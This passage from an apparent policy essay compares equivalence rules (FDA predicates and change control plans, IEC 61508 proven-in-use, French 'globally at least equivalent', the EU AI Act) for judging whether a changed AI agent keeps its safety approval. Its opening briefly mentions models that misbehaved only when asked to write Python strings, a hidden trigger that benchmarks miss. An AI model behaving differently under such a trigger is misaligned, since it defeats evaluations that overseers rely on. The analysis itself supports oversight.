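Requiring both conditions makes sense because each can expose problems that the other doesn't. Benchmarks may miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, as with the models that misbehaved only when asked to write Python strings. Knowing that a company had fine-tuned the model on flawed code would be a reason to look further, even if the model scored well. Neither condition helps if the reference model is more dangerous than people think.

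### Medical devices in the United States

American law has let products inherit trust from other products for decades. A company can usually sell a moderate-risk medical device if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. It does not have to prove from scratch that the new device is safe and effective.

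The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Similar components therefore make the company's task easier, but good performance evidence can make up for different ones.

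The predicate may be a competitor's product, so the two are clearly separate devices. The FDA's rule relies on resemblance alone. Similarly, the sister company can use the original invoice agent's record because its own agent is an exact copy.

Substantial equivalence, like other "close enough" relations, is not transitive. A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier one, so differences can build up along a chain of devices.

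A manufacturer that changes its own device needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. Under the FDA's software guidance, a change made only to return a device to its cleared specification is unlikely to need a new submission, whereas a strict test of unchanged components would count such a repair against the device.

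Software that learns from new data would need new submissions rather often, so Congress in 2022 gave a legal basis to "predetermined change control plans". According to guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each new version must meet
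- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a set of test scans that weren't used in training. This threshold serves as an equivalence margin. If the FDA authorises the plan and a new version meets the threshold, the company can release it without another submission.

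The EU's exception for planned changes is similar, but the FDA reviews the American plan in advance, while the vendor of a European hiring system approves its own. The American rule also gives some protection against gradual decline, because a later device that uses this software as its predicate must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one the company has since changed under its plan.

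### Industrial equipment and French railways

Of these rules, the closest to component identity is the "proven in use" rule in IEC 61508, the safety standard that Salako and colleagues called "too Draconian". It lets an engineer justify a part of a safety system by its operating history instead of by how its makers developed it. The history must belong to a specific configuration of the part and show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely.

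The 2010 edition is slightly more lenient about operating conditions than about the configuration. If the old and new conditions differ, the engineer can still use the operating history after showing, by analysis and tests, that the differences do not make dangerous faults too likely. Under this rule, Ariane 5's engineers would have had to compare its trajectory with Ariane 4's before relying on the earlier flights. That comparison would probably have exposed the fault.

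The standard has four levels of reliability for safety functions. For a function that rarely has to act, the second-lowest level requires it to fail on fewer than one occasion in 100. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 300 occasions without a failure, all with the same configuration, to support that claim from experience alone. An agent that processed 90 invoices between updates could never reach that number. The requirement for an unchanged configuration suits a pressure valve controller that stays the same for ten years much better than it suits an AI agent.

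French rail law takes nearly the opposite approach. A new or substantially modified system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This principle is called *globalement au moins équivalent*, usually translated as "globally at least equivalent", although "overall" would be closer. A metro operator may replace drivers with software, and so change most of what controls the trains, if passengers, staff and bystanders are at least as safe as before.

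This is a one-sided behavioural test, because the new metro system may be safer than the old one but not less safe. The test makes this a legal requirement, whereas an assessor's no-worse-than-existing belief expresses it as a probability. The old system's record sets the level of safety that the new system has to reach, but it does not count as evidence that the new system reaches it.

"Overall" also allows a decrease in one danger to offset an increase in another. Automatic trains might have fewer collisions but more accidents at the doors, and whether that is acceptable depends on how the assessor weighs the two. The French rule can therefore hide a change in the mix of failures, as a single severity score can.

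### What carries over, and who has to show it

| Rule | Nearest criterion | What the changed or new system can inherit | Who makes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (EU) | Neither; planned changes, compliance and purpose | The whole assessment if the change is not substantial, otherwise the tests it does not affect | The provider, in many cases without outside review |
| Similarly safe or safer (EU code) | Both, in a one-sided form | Relief from some checks on a particular risk | The AI company |
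| Substantial equivalence (US) | Purpose, plus similar technology or evidence of performance | A route to market based on the predicate | The manufacturer, to the FDA |
| Change control plan (US) | Behaviour, within a list of permitted changes | The existing authorisation | The manufacturer, under a plan that the FDA has reviewed |
| Proven in use (IEC 61508) | Component identity, with similar conditions | The operating history | Whoever wants to rely on the history |
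| Globally at least equivalent (France) | Behaviour, one-sided and overall | A safety target, but no evidence of meeting it | Whoever wants to run the new system |

The burden of proof falls mainly on whoever makes or uses the changed product, which is reasonable because they know most about it and gain from keeping the old approval. The rules differ more in how they treat inconclusive evidence. The engineer in the earlier example found 2 failures in 100 invoices with the old agent and 6 in 100 with the new one. Under an American change control plan with a sensible margin, the new version would fail its test, and the company could not release it until it had better evidence. The same would be true under the French rule if the authority insisted on proof that the new system was no worse.

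Under the EU AI Act, a similar result could favour the provider, because the definition requires a new assessment when a change affects compliance but does not specify how sure the provider must be that there is no effect. A provider could run a small test, find no significant difference, and conclude that the change was not substantial. Under the recital's wording, "may affect", doubt would count against the provider. The Commission's guidelines could settle this by requiring a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.
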